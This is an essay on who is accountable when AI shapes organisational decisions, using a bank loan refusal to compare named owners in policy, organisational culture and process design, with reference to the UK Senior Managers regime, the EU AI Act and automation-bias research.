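# Accountability for AI-assisted decisions in organisations: policy, culture or system design

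## What accountability means when AI has shaped a decision

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system recommends, ranks, drafts or filters, and a person or organisation adopts the result. For example, a bank refuses a loan based on a computed score, or a doctor acts on a scan that software has marked as suspicious. The decision formally belongs to the bank or the doctor, but software that another company may have built did much of the work behind it, and a person harmed by the result can struggle to find out who has to explain it.

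Organisations have three main ways of making sure that someone is accountable for an AI-assisted decision. They can name a responsible person in written policy, rely on culture and professional habit, or design the decision process so that people cannot easily skip the checks. Advocates of the three disagree about how far each can be relied on, especially when staff are short of time or afraid of blame.

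### Accountability as a relationship

People often use "accountability" as little more than praise for an organisation that behaves openly and fairly. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared the word in that use to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, proposed a narrower definition that AI researchers have since taken up. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The forum need not punish anyone itself, since an ombudsman, for example, can expose bad conduct and leave enforcement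 to others.

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences, directly or through others. That person may judge the result (outcome accountability) or how the decision-maker reached it (process accountability).

Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, even if the forum never uses it, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency alone falls short for a similar reason, since an organisation can publish a great deal without anyone in particular having the standing to question it. This distinction matters for AI because vendors and researchers attach the word "accountability" to many technical products. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, found it applied to data logs, blockchains, software that explains a model's output,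 and the presence of a human in the loop. By Bovens's test, a log is material for an account, but somebody still has to give the account and somebody else has to be able to demand it.

### A lending example

For example, a bank might receive 300 loan applications a day. A model scores each one and recommends approval or refusal. One loan officer is the reviewer, the person who looks at an AI output before it takes effect. If the officer works eight hours without a break, they have 96 seconds on average for each application. The head of credit owns the lending policy, including the minimum score for approval. An outside supplier built the model.

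One applicant left work for eight months to care for a parent and has since returned to a steady job. The gap in her payroll record lowers the score the model gives her. She attached a letter explaining the absence, which would have qualified her under the bank's own policy, but the model cannot read it. The central point of a discussion of loan decisions on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) is that a computer can process only the kinds of data its makers equipped it to receive. The officer could have read the letter, but he confirmed the refusal without opening it, and the applicant complains.

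Her complaint starts a fragile accountability relationship. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from Bovens's definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The bank can answer to the applicant through its complaints office, but she has little power to judge it or impose consequences. A court, a regulator or an ombudsman may have that power. Inside the bank, the officer answers to the head of credit, who answers to the board. These forums may want different accounts, such as an explanation of a single refusal or of a year of refusals.

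### Four senses of responsibility

The question of who is responsible for the refusal has several answers, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job, and for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. The courts found him legally responsible, and he remained morally responsible for the deaths. Hart also used responsibility to mean mental capacity, which a doctor assesses when judging whether the captain was sane.

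*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and assumes that the people involved have the capacity for responsibility. That leaves four senses of responsibility: having the task, causing the result, deserving blame and being legally liable. The applicant would get a different answer depending on which sense is meant.

**Having the task.** The officer's task was to review her application, and the head of credit's was to set a workable policy. The supplier had whatever testing and documentation duties its contract laid down. The model had a task too, but according to Porter and colleagues it could have no moral or legal duty, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. They also say that the organisation should state a task clearly, fit it to the context, make it achievable with the support available, and keep it from conflicting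 with the person's other duties. The officer's task seems to fail the last two criteria. A person with 96 seconds per file cannot read every letter, and a target of 300 files conflicts with an instruction to read them. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, lists three ways that dividing tasks between people can fail: nobody has the task, two parties have it, or nobody has told the person who has it. At the bank, the supplier may assume that an officer reads the letters, while the officer assumes that the score already reflects them.

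Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The test doesn't rank causes by importance. The supplier's choice of data fields, the head of credit's choice of cut-off, the model's score and the officer's confirmation all count as causes. Almost everyone involved is therefore responsible in this causal sense, which helps an investigator who wants to prevent the next error but does little for an applicant who wants to know whom to hold to account.

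**Deserving blame.** A person who caused an outcome deserves blame only if they could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. The officer could have opened this particular letter, but not all of them. The head of credit had more time to think and more power to change the workload, so her share of the blame may be larger, particularly if earlier complaints had reached her. The supplier's share depends largely on whether it knew that the model penalised career breaks and whether it told the bank. Porter and colleagues expect many such answers to be matters of degree.

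**Being legally liable.** In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. It is uncertain whether a lender owes this duty to an applicant it rejects, who may have a better claim under credit or discrimination statutes. If the officer committed a legal wrong, the bank can be vicariously liable as his employer, even if no manager did anything blameworthy. The supplier owes its contractual duties to the bank, and with few exceptions the applicant cannot enforce them.

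So the bank may owe the applicant compensation for a mistake even though the officer deserves only a little blame for it. The supplier, whose choices helped cause the mistake, may owe the applicant nothing. This is not necessarily unjust, but it means that settling one kind of responsibility does not settle the others.

### Why AI strains these ideas

The oldest of the difficulties predates AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, hierarchical responsibility, which puts the burden on the person at the top, and collective responsibility, which puts it on the group. He argued that both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official caused and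 whether they acted willingly. In the bank's case, his approach would require finding out what the head of credit, the officer and the supplier's engineers each did and knew, which takes far more work than saying that the head of credit answers for everything or that the bank made a mistake.

Computing increases both the number of people involved in a decision and the excuses available to them. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) described four barriers to accountability, and Nissenbaum later revised them for machine learning with Cooper and colleagues.

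- *Many hands.* Software comes from teams and companies that build on one another's components. A model may now also contain a part that another firm trained on data which the lender has never seen.
- *Bugs.* People treat errors as a natural hazard of software, and so as nobody's fault. Statistical models make the excuse more plausible. If a supplier promises 94% accuracy and the model delivers it, the supplier can describe every wrong answer as one of the expected 6%.
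- *The computer as scapegoat.* Staff say that the system refused the loan. Nissenbaum likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing.
- *Ownership without liability.* Software companies claim the rights of owners while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for harm.

These barriers mostly make it hard to identify a responsible person who does exist. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a model's components as a technical problem that engineers can address. Andreas Matthias went further in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that in some cases no such person exists. He argued that responsibility requires control, which in turn requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, and the operator accepts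 responsibility by using it as specified. This arrangement no longer works when a machine keeps learning in use. One of his examples is an adaptive lift system that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted the behaviour that the system had since learned, and the operator did not choose it. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed.

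Matthias saw a problem with the obvious remedy of having a person check the machine. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, he observed that if every machine could have a controlling expert, nobody would need the machine. The bank has a milder version of this problem. It bought the model to avoid paying enough officers to assess 300 applications properly, and it now relies on one officer to catch the model's mistakes.

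The width of the gap at the bank depends partly on whether the model stays fixed after delivery. If it does, the bank can test it on past cases and learn roughly how often it errs. Matthias would answer that a known error rate does not establish who is responsible for a particular error. That seems too quick, because somebody chose to lend on a model with that error rate and chose how many people would check it, and those are ordinary human decisions with foreseeable results. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, although the law can make an employer pay without a finding that anyone had full control. The gap is most convincing as a claim about blame for a single unforeseeable output, and much less convincing as a claim that nobody has to answer for the system.

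Checking is also psychologically difficult because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's advice without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. The officer who confirmed the refusal without reading the letter made a commission error.

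In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka tested how people perform with an automated aid that sometimes fails. Eighty undergraduates performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. On average they rated the aid as less reliable than it was, so blind faith in it does not explain these errors. The aided group still did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aid improved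 overall performance but made students worse at catching its failures, and the ability to catch failures is what matters to a bank that relies on its officer as a safeguard.

The pattern extends beyond students at a simulator. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that experts as well as novices became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention, and that practice alone did not remove the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis, though its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

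Distrusting the AI does not solve the problem, because a loan officer who overrode every refusal would catch all the wrong ones but also approve many bad loans. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how people work with AI, therefore says tests must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

### Three approaches

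The first approach is to have a named owner, a person whom a written policy or rule makes answerable for a decision or an AI system. At the bank, the policy might say that the head of credit answers for the model and its cut-off, and that the officer answers for each refusal he confirms. The UK's Senior Managers regime applies the idea by law, making named executives of financial firms personally answerable for their areas of business. This approach addresses responsibility as a task by settling, before anything goes wrong, who will have to appear before the forum.

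Others trust in organisational discipline, meaning the shared habits, norms and professional standards that lead people to check, question and take responsibility for decisions without being forced to. On this view, the officer opens the letter because a competent lender does, and he tells the head of credit when the queue is too long for him to do so. Porter and colleagues describe a further sense of responsibility that fits this view, in which it is a virtue. It is more open-ended than the definable duties that someone assigns to a role, and people take it on voluntarily.

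Process design means arranging the steps, permissions, records and workloads of a decision so that people cannot easily skip some of the checks. The bank's software could prevent the officer from recording a decision until he has opened every attachment, or hide the score until he has entered his own first view. It could also limit how many files he handles each day, or send a sample of refusals to a second officer. Process design changes the conditions he works under, including how much he knows and controls when he decides.

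Most organisations combine policy, culture and system design. A process needs someone with the authority to set it up, and a named owner needs staff who will report problems. The dispute is over which one an organisation should rely on when the others weaken.

### What counts as pressure

Four pressures weaken them most, and the first is time. In an extreme case, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. Short deadlines leave less time for checking, but it is less certain whether they also make people more inclined to follow a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports conflicting earlier findings and suggests that the effect depends on the task and its context.

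High volume can be a problem even when a reviewer has enough time for each file, because the reviewer may lose attention after two hundred correct recommendations in a row. Cost targets contribute to both time pressure and volume, since they determine whether the bank employs one officer or four. Under these three pressures, reviewers usually end up rubber-stamping AI outputs, which means approving them without examining them.

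Fear of blame, by contrast, can make people more careful about the wrong things. If the officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank's records will show his name beside the loss. If he confirms a wrong refusal, the applicant usually goes elsewhere and nobody at the bank learns of the mistake. He therefore has a reason to agree with the model's refusals whatever the letter says. He may also fear becoming a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Fear of blame also discourages people from talking about mistakes afterwards. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from the health service body NHS England that advises people investigating patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because readers associate it with blame and liability.

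## The case for naming an owner in policy

After the wrong refusal, everyone at the bank can plausibly think that the applicant's letter was somebody else's job. Advocates of named ownership want the bank to decide whose job it is before the model goes live, when there is no failure yet for anyone to disown. A written assignment prevents the task from falling to nobody or to two people, provided that the bank tells the person it has assigned.

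Naming an owner also affects how the bank spends money. A fine on the bank falls mostly on its shareholders, but a penalty on the head of credit falls on someone who can decide how many loan officers to employ, which the officer who confirmed the refusal cannot do. If a run of wrong refusals could end her career, she is more likely to think a second officer is worth the salary. She also has a reason to delay a model that nobody has tested properly.

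A named owner gives people outside the bank someone to question. Bovens's definition of accountability requires both an actor and a forum, and the actor can be hard to find in an organisation with several committees. A regulator who knows from the start that the head of credit answers for lending decisions can ask her why the cut-off was so high and what she did about earlier complaints.

A rule can name an owner in advance and still judge them on their own conduct. Thompson's objection to hierarchical responsibility, that it blames the person at the top whatever they did, seems to count less against such a rule. The UK's Senior Managers regime works roughly this way, and is the most developed example in the sectors where AI already makes or shapes decisions about customers.

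### How the Senior Managers regime works

The regime was a response to the financial crisis and the Libor scandal, in which traders manipulated a benchmark interest rate. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime started with banks in March 2016, and the authorities later extended it to insurers and most other regulated financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce it. The FCA oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the PRA, which is part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

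A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Its application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person will manage, and the firm must update the statement when the job changes significantly. The regulators also list "prescribed responsibilities", such as the firm's defences against financial crime, which the firm must assign to named senior managers. Larger firms keep a map that shows how the statements fit together, so that gaps and overlaps are visible.

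If the firm breaks a rule, the duty of responsibility allows the regulator to act against the senior manager who was responsible for the activity concerned. The regulator has to show that the breach occurred, that the activity was within the manager's responsibilities at the time, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. Parliament had first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped that plan in 2016.

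The reasonable steps test compares a manager's conduct with what a competent person in that position could reasonably have done at the time, without hindsight. Relevant facts include what the manager knew or should have known, the size and complexity of the business, and whether they delegated to someone suitable and supervised that person. Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their business effectively and keep it within the regulations. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, guidance on those rules stresses "personal culpability", including whether the conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard.

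**Sanctions.** A regulator can fine a manager, censure them publicly, restrict or suspend their approval, or ban them from the industry.

The case closest to AI is an IT failure at TSB, a retail bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform that a sister company, Sabis, had built and was to run. Many customers lost access to their accounts, and the regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the supplier properly, and in particular that he had not obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready. The PRA did not need to show that he had caused the technical faults. A lender that buys a scoring model from an outside supplier is in a similar position, and its executives would find it hard to argue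 that relying on the supplier's assurances was enough.

### Evidence that personal accountability changes behaviour

The PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime drew partly on a survey of firms. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. However, they were describing their own conduct to their supervisor, and the survey had no comparison group of similar firms outside the regime. The survey is better evidence that managers know their responsibilities than that customers receive better decisions.

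The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. A wilfully false certificate carries a prison term of up to 20 years. Accounting is a useful comparison for AI-assisted decisions because the executives sign for figures that hundreds of other people have produced.

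Investors' reactions to the first certificates were mixed. In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Beverly Hirtle, in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006), studied the 42 bank holding companies in this group and found that their shares rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points more than expected around certification. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), studied the wider group and found no detectable market reaction. One possible explanation is that banks' accounts are harder for outsiders to read, so investors learn more from a personal guarantee. Share prices measure what investors believed about the accounts, and only indirectly how executives behaved.

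Cohen, Dey and Lys examined behaviour more directly in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). They used company accounts from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how much companies used two methods of making profits look better. A company can adjust its accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or change its operations, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Manipulation of estimates rose until the Act passed in 2002 and then fell significantly, while manipulation of operations had been falling and rose after the Act. Executives seem to have switched from a method that auditors and prosecutors could challenge to one that looked like ordinary management, even though it may have cost their companies more.

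The study cannot isolate the effect of the signature, because the Act also strengthened audit committees and required reports on internal controls, and the scandals had made everyone more cautious. But the substitution is relevant to a bank under cost pressure. An executive accountable for having a human review each refusal can keep the reviewer but increase the caseload, and the records will still show that a human reviewed every file.

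Punishment has also proved less certain than the statute suggests. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive charged under the certification provision. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud of about $2.7 billion, and five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. A criminal case over a false certificate requires proof that the executive knew it was false. The Senior Managers regime has a lower threshold, because managers can fail the reasonable-steps test if they did not know something they should have found out. The British approach therefore suits AI better, because executives will often be able to say truthfully that they did not know what the model was doing.

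### How UK regulators have applied the regime to AI

Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* lists three options that the FCA has raised for senior managers: a new prescribed responsibility for AI, an addition to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, or guidance on how the reasonable-steps duty extends to AI. When the Bank of England and the FCA consulted on AI in October 2022, respondents thought existing governance structures and the Senior Managers regime were sufficient for AI risks, according to *FS2/23*, the Bank's October 2023 summary of the responses. Many respondents were firms that any new rule would have bound, so their view carries limited weight.

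The regulators' third survey on AI, published in November 2024, found that most firms were using AI. Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey* reports that 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of how it worked, against 34% that reported a complete understanding. The survey also found that 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but most firms listed three or more accountable people or bodies. Naming several owners may not settle whose job it is to watch the model, because each could assume that another is doing it.

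On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Aveni, points out that the report quotes David Geale of the FCA as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for such harm. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the committee also appears to have heard that unclear standards and fear of personal liability may be discouraging firms from adopting AI. An owner who does not know what will count as reasonable may refuse a useful tool, or approve it and spend money on legal advice instead of testing.

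In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a study it had commissioned of AI's long-term effect on retail finance. The review describes a scale of autonomy on which people hand more and more tasks to AI. As HSF Kramer, another law firm, describes the scale, a person operates the AI at the first level, approves key steps at the fourth, and only observes at the fifth. The bank's loan officer is roughly at the fourth level. Freshfields (2026) comments that accountability and human oversight become considerably more complex as autonomy grows. Even so, the review left the Senior Managers regime unchanged, and A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected clarification on autonomous AI instead of new duties.

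On 19 October 2026 the FCA published the promised guidance, a set of examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on the regulator's supervision of firms, engagement with industry and AI testing programmes. The paper covers governance and accountability, the treatment of customers, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Wraight (2026) reported in *Data Quality for AI Governance* that the FCA found governance lagging behind deployment, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

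These findings complicate the case for named ownership. The FCA still found unclear accountability for AI, although banks had been under the regime for more than ten years and most other firms for almost seven. A defender can reply that the regime has not yet had its effect, because no AI case has shown managers what consequences they face for a failure. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect supervision and enforcement over the failings, which the FCA found at more than 200 firms. Critics can argue that managers still do not know what standard they have to meet. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

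As of early December 2026, the regulators have not created a senior management function or a prescribed responsibility specifically for AI. Responsibility follows the business area, and the FCA confirmed in November that this holds when a firm uses AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A good argument for this arrangement is that a single "head of AI" would answer for lending, insurance claims and complaints without running any of them, and the managers who do run them would have an excuse to stop asking questions. The drawback is that responsibilities overlap, because the chief operations officer normally looks after technology and the chief risk officer looks after risk controls. Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that a business manager could escape responsibility by pointing to either of them.

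### Named people in EU and Canadian rules

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to name people at a lower level. It treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except software that detects fraud. Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

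These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed amendments that delay them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

The AI Act and the Senior Managers regime address different weaknesses. Under Article 26, the bank would have to check whether its loan officer has the authority and enough support to override the model, which a British statement of responsibilities can leave open. But the Act places the legal duty and the fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, on the organisation. The overseer need not be an executive, and no executive is personally accountable under the Act if the overseer lacks time. A bank subject to both would have one named person who can intervene and another who is accountable for whether they can.

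Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies the idea of a named owner to government systems that make or support administrative decisions about the public, such as those on benefits or visas. It makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for each system, unless the department head names someone else. That official must complete an impact assessment before the system is used, publish the results, and test the system for bias. Because the directive attaches ownership to the programme, the official who answers for the AI also controls the budget and staff of the service that uses it. The published results give outsiders something specific to question the official about, which the bank's applicant does not have.

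### The assignment at the bank

Suppose that the bank is in the UK and that the head of credit holds a senior management function covering consumer lending. Her statement of responsibilities might then include this clause:

> The head of credit is responsible for all consumer lending decisions, including refusals that a scoring model recommends and a loan officer confirms. She approves the model, its cut-off score and the number of files per officer, and may suspend the model at any time without further approval.

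The bank would then set out the other roles around hers.

| Person | Answers for | Answers to | Power the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of credit | The model's use, the cut-off, caseloads and the rate of wrong refusals | The board and the regulators | Suspend the model, hire officers |
| Loan officer | Reading the file before confirming a refusal | The head of credit | Override the score, hold a file that needs more time |
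| Chief operations officer | The supplier contract, system changes and records | The board and the regulators | Block an update |
| Chief risk officer | Independent testing of the model | The board and the regulators | Report failures directly to the board |
| Complaints manager | Replying to applicants and reporting patterns in complaints | The head of compliance | Reopen a refusal |

The last column matters most, because an assignment without the matching power only determines who takes the blame. The word "including" in the clause is deliberate, because without it the head of credit could argue that a refusal became the officer's own decision once the officer had confirmed it.

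The assignment requires a calculation that nobody at the bank had to make before. Suppose that one application in five includes a letter or other document, and that reading it and checking it against the policy takes five minutes. Those 60 files would take five hours of the officer's eight-hour day, leaving 45 seconds for each of the other 240. The head of credit can hire a second officer, send fewer files to each reviewer, or accept that some letters will go unread. If she accepts unread letters, a regulator can ask her about that decision, whereas before the assignment letters went unread without anyone deciding that they should.

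But the clause alone doesn't give the officer more time, and the head of credit may have her own cost targets. If the board refuses her request for a second officer, she can record the refusal and keep lending. The record may protect her under the reasonable-steps test, but it doesn't help the applicant. The bank could reduce this problem by requiring the board to respond to such requests in writing, which would make its members accountable for the refusal too.

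### Executives and opaque models

Critics of named ownership argue that an executive cannot fairly answer for a model that nobody can fully explain. The Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of AI tools because the tools were complex and opaque. Addleshaw Goddard adds that when a supplier keeps its model secret, detailed investigation may not be realistic. This is a practical example of Matthias's responsibility gap, since the executive seems to lack the knowledge and control that blame requires.

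The usual reply is that the executive is accountable for taking reasonable steps, not for the model's inner workings. Abarca's case depended on the assurance he had obtained from a supplier, and an executive can ask for assurance without being able to write the software. Addleshaw Goddard infers from earlier enforcement cases that senior managers should consider what a tool is for, understand what it depends on, check how staff tested and approved it, and monitor its performance. None of these steps requires an executive to explain an individual score.

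Monitoring can reveal a lot about an opaque model. If 5% of its decisions are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong decision (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The head of credit could have an experienced lender reassess 60 refusals each month from the full file, including the letters, without seeing the model's score. She would soon learn that career breaks were leading to wrong refusals, even if the supplier never disclosed how the model weighs them. The method depends on the lender recognising a wrong refusal, and it would probably miss a fault that affects one applicant in ten thousand.

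Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case, in which a senior manager approves a tool that performed well in a pilot, after advisers warn that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and seriously harms customers. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable for approving the tool, but thinks the matter is arguable under the current rules.

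Whether the manager has met her duty probably depends on when the regulator asks. At a bank with 300 applications a day, a 5% failure rate affects 15 people daily. On the first day, she can point to the pilot and the safeguards. After three months, more than a thousand people may have been harmed, and her duty covers breaches she allows to continue as well as those she fails to prevent. The relevant facts by then are how soon she learned of the failures and whether she suspended the tool. She does not need to understand the model to learn of failures or suspend the tool.

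Some harms will occur even when everyone takes reasonable steps. No individual then deserves a penalty, but the named owner still has to explain what happened. This argument is weaker when a manager cannot get even basic evidence about the model's performance. If a supplier will not let the bank test the model on past applications with known outcomes, the reasonable step may be to buy a different model.

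## The case for organisational culture and professional discipline

The head of credit can be held accountable for every refusal at the bank, but she does not see the officer decide whether to open a letter, and usually nobody else does either. Advocates of organisational discipline argue that such decisions depend on what the officer thinks a competent lender does and what he expects to happen to him if he questions the model.

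They add that nobody can write a rule for every case. If the bank required officers to read letters about career breaks, the next wrong refusal might come from a payroll error or a change of name. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, points out that people in safety-critical jobs knowingly adapt written guidance, and have to, because real work involves time limits and endless variation that the guidance leaves out.

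Culture also affects the other safeguards. In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in several slices line up. The bank has at least four slices: the supplier's testing, the cut-off score, the officer's review and the complaints office. Reason argued in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that only culture is pervasive enough to affect all the defences. If everyone at the bank assumes the model is usually right, all four slices may have a hole in the same place.

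### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations have stayed alert for years while very little went wrong. From the 1980s, social scientists based mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan studied US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres, which did exacting work under time pressure with few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two of the main theorists of these "high-reliability organisations", identified five habits that they share. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026), a review of hospital programmes, defines these habits. Each would change what happens at the bank when a score looks wrong.

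| Habit | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treating near misses as warnings | The officer reports a wrong refusal even though he caught it in time |
| Reluctance to simplify | Distrusting easy explanations | He asks what the applicant has in common with others, instead of putting the case down to the model's normal error rate |
| Sensitivity to operations | Watching for threats in the daily work | The head of credit knows how many letters went unread this week |
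| Commitment to resilience | Correcting errors continually and limiting their harm | The bank reopens similar refusals while the supplier investigates |
| Deference to expertise | Listening to whoever knows most, whatever their rank | An experienced officer can halt a type of refusal he distrusts |

Deferring to experts matters most under time pressure. Reason describes organisations that run on ordinary hierarchy until an emergency, hand control to the experts on the spot, and return to hierarchy afterwards. They also rehearse familiar failures and try to imagine new ones.

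These habits would be harder to sustain in a bank. An aircraft carrier's crew sees a failed landing at once and could die in the next one, whereas a wrong refusal harms someone outside the bank who may never contact it again. The bank's officers would have to look for failures, for example by practising on old refusals that turned out to be wrong.

### Just culture

People will report mistakes only if they expect fair treatment. A just culture, as Reason defines it, is one whose members share an understanding of where the line between blameless and blameworthy conduct lies. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) quotes a similar definition from European aviation law, under which organisations do not punish front-line staff for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training" but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive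 acts.

*Adverse event reporting and patient safety* sets out three categories of conduct that hospitals often use. Managers respond to human error by redesigning the system and to at-risk behaviour by coaching. They may discipline someone for reckless behaviour, which means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. An officer who clicks the wrong button has made a human error. Skipping letters because everyone does is at-risk behaviour, and refusing an applicant while ignoring a letter he knows would qualify her is reckless.

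Dekker doubts that anyone can draw these lines in advance, and thinks it matters more who draws them. If the head of credit decides whether the officer was negligent, she is also judging a workload that she set. Dekker would keep accountability but make it forward-looking, so that the people involved have to explain what needs to change and who will change it. He argues that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors more than from making them, and cites a 50% drop in incident reports after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss.

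AI makes the line harder to draw. Franchina (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, describes two test cases in which an incident results after a controller ignores a correct AI suggestion or follows a wrong one. In the corresponding cases, a bank with a just culture would ask what the officer could have known, regardless of whether he had overridden the model or agreed with it. That would remove much of his reason to accept the model's refusals just to avoid blame. Baumgartner and Malakis add that controllers receive no formal training in AI, so it would be hard to blame them for mishandling it. By the same reasoning, a bank that never told its officers that the model cannot read letters has a weak case against an officer who assumed that it could.

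### Psychological safety

An officer who thinks the model is wrong may have to tell the person who approved it. Psychological safety is the belief that people at work can speak candidly without suffering for it. Lee and Dahinten (2021), in *Psychological Safety as a Mediator of the Relationship Between Inclusive Leadership*, surveyed 526 nurses in South Korea and found that those with more inclusive managers were more willing to speak up and report errors, partly because they felt safer. At the bank, an officer who felt safe would mention a refusal that seemed odd, even if he could not yet prove it was wrong.

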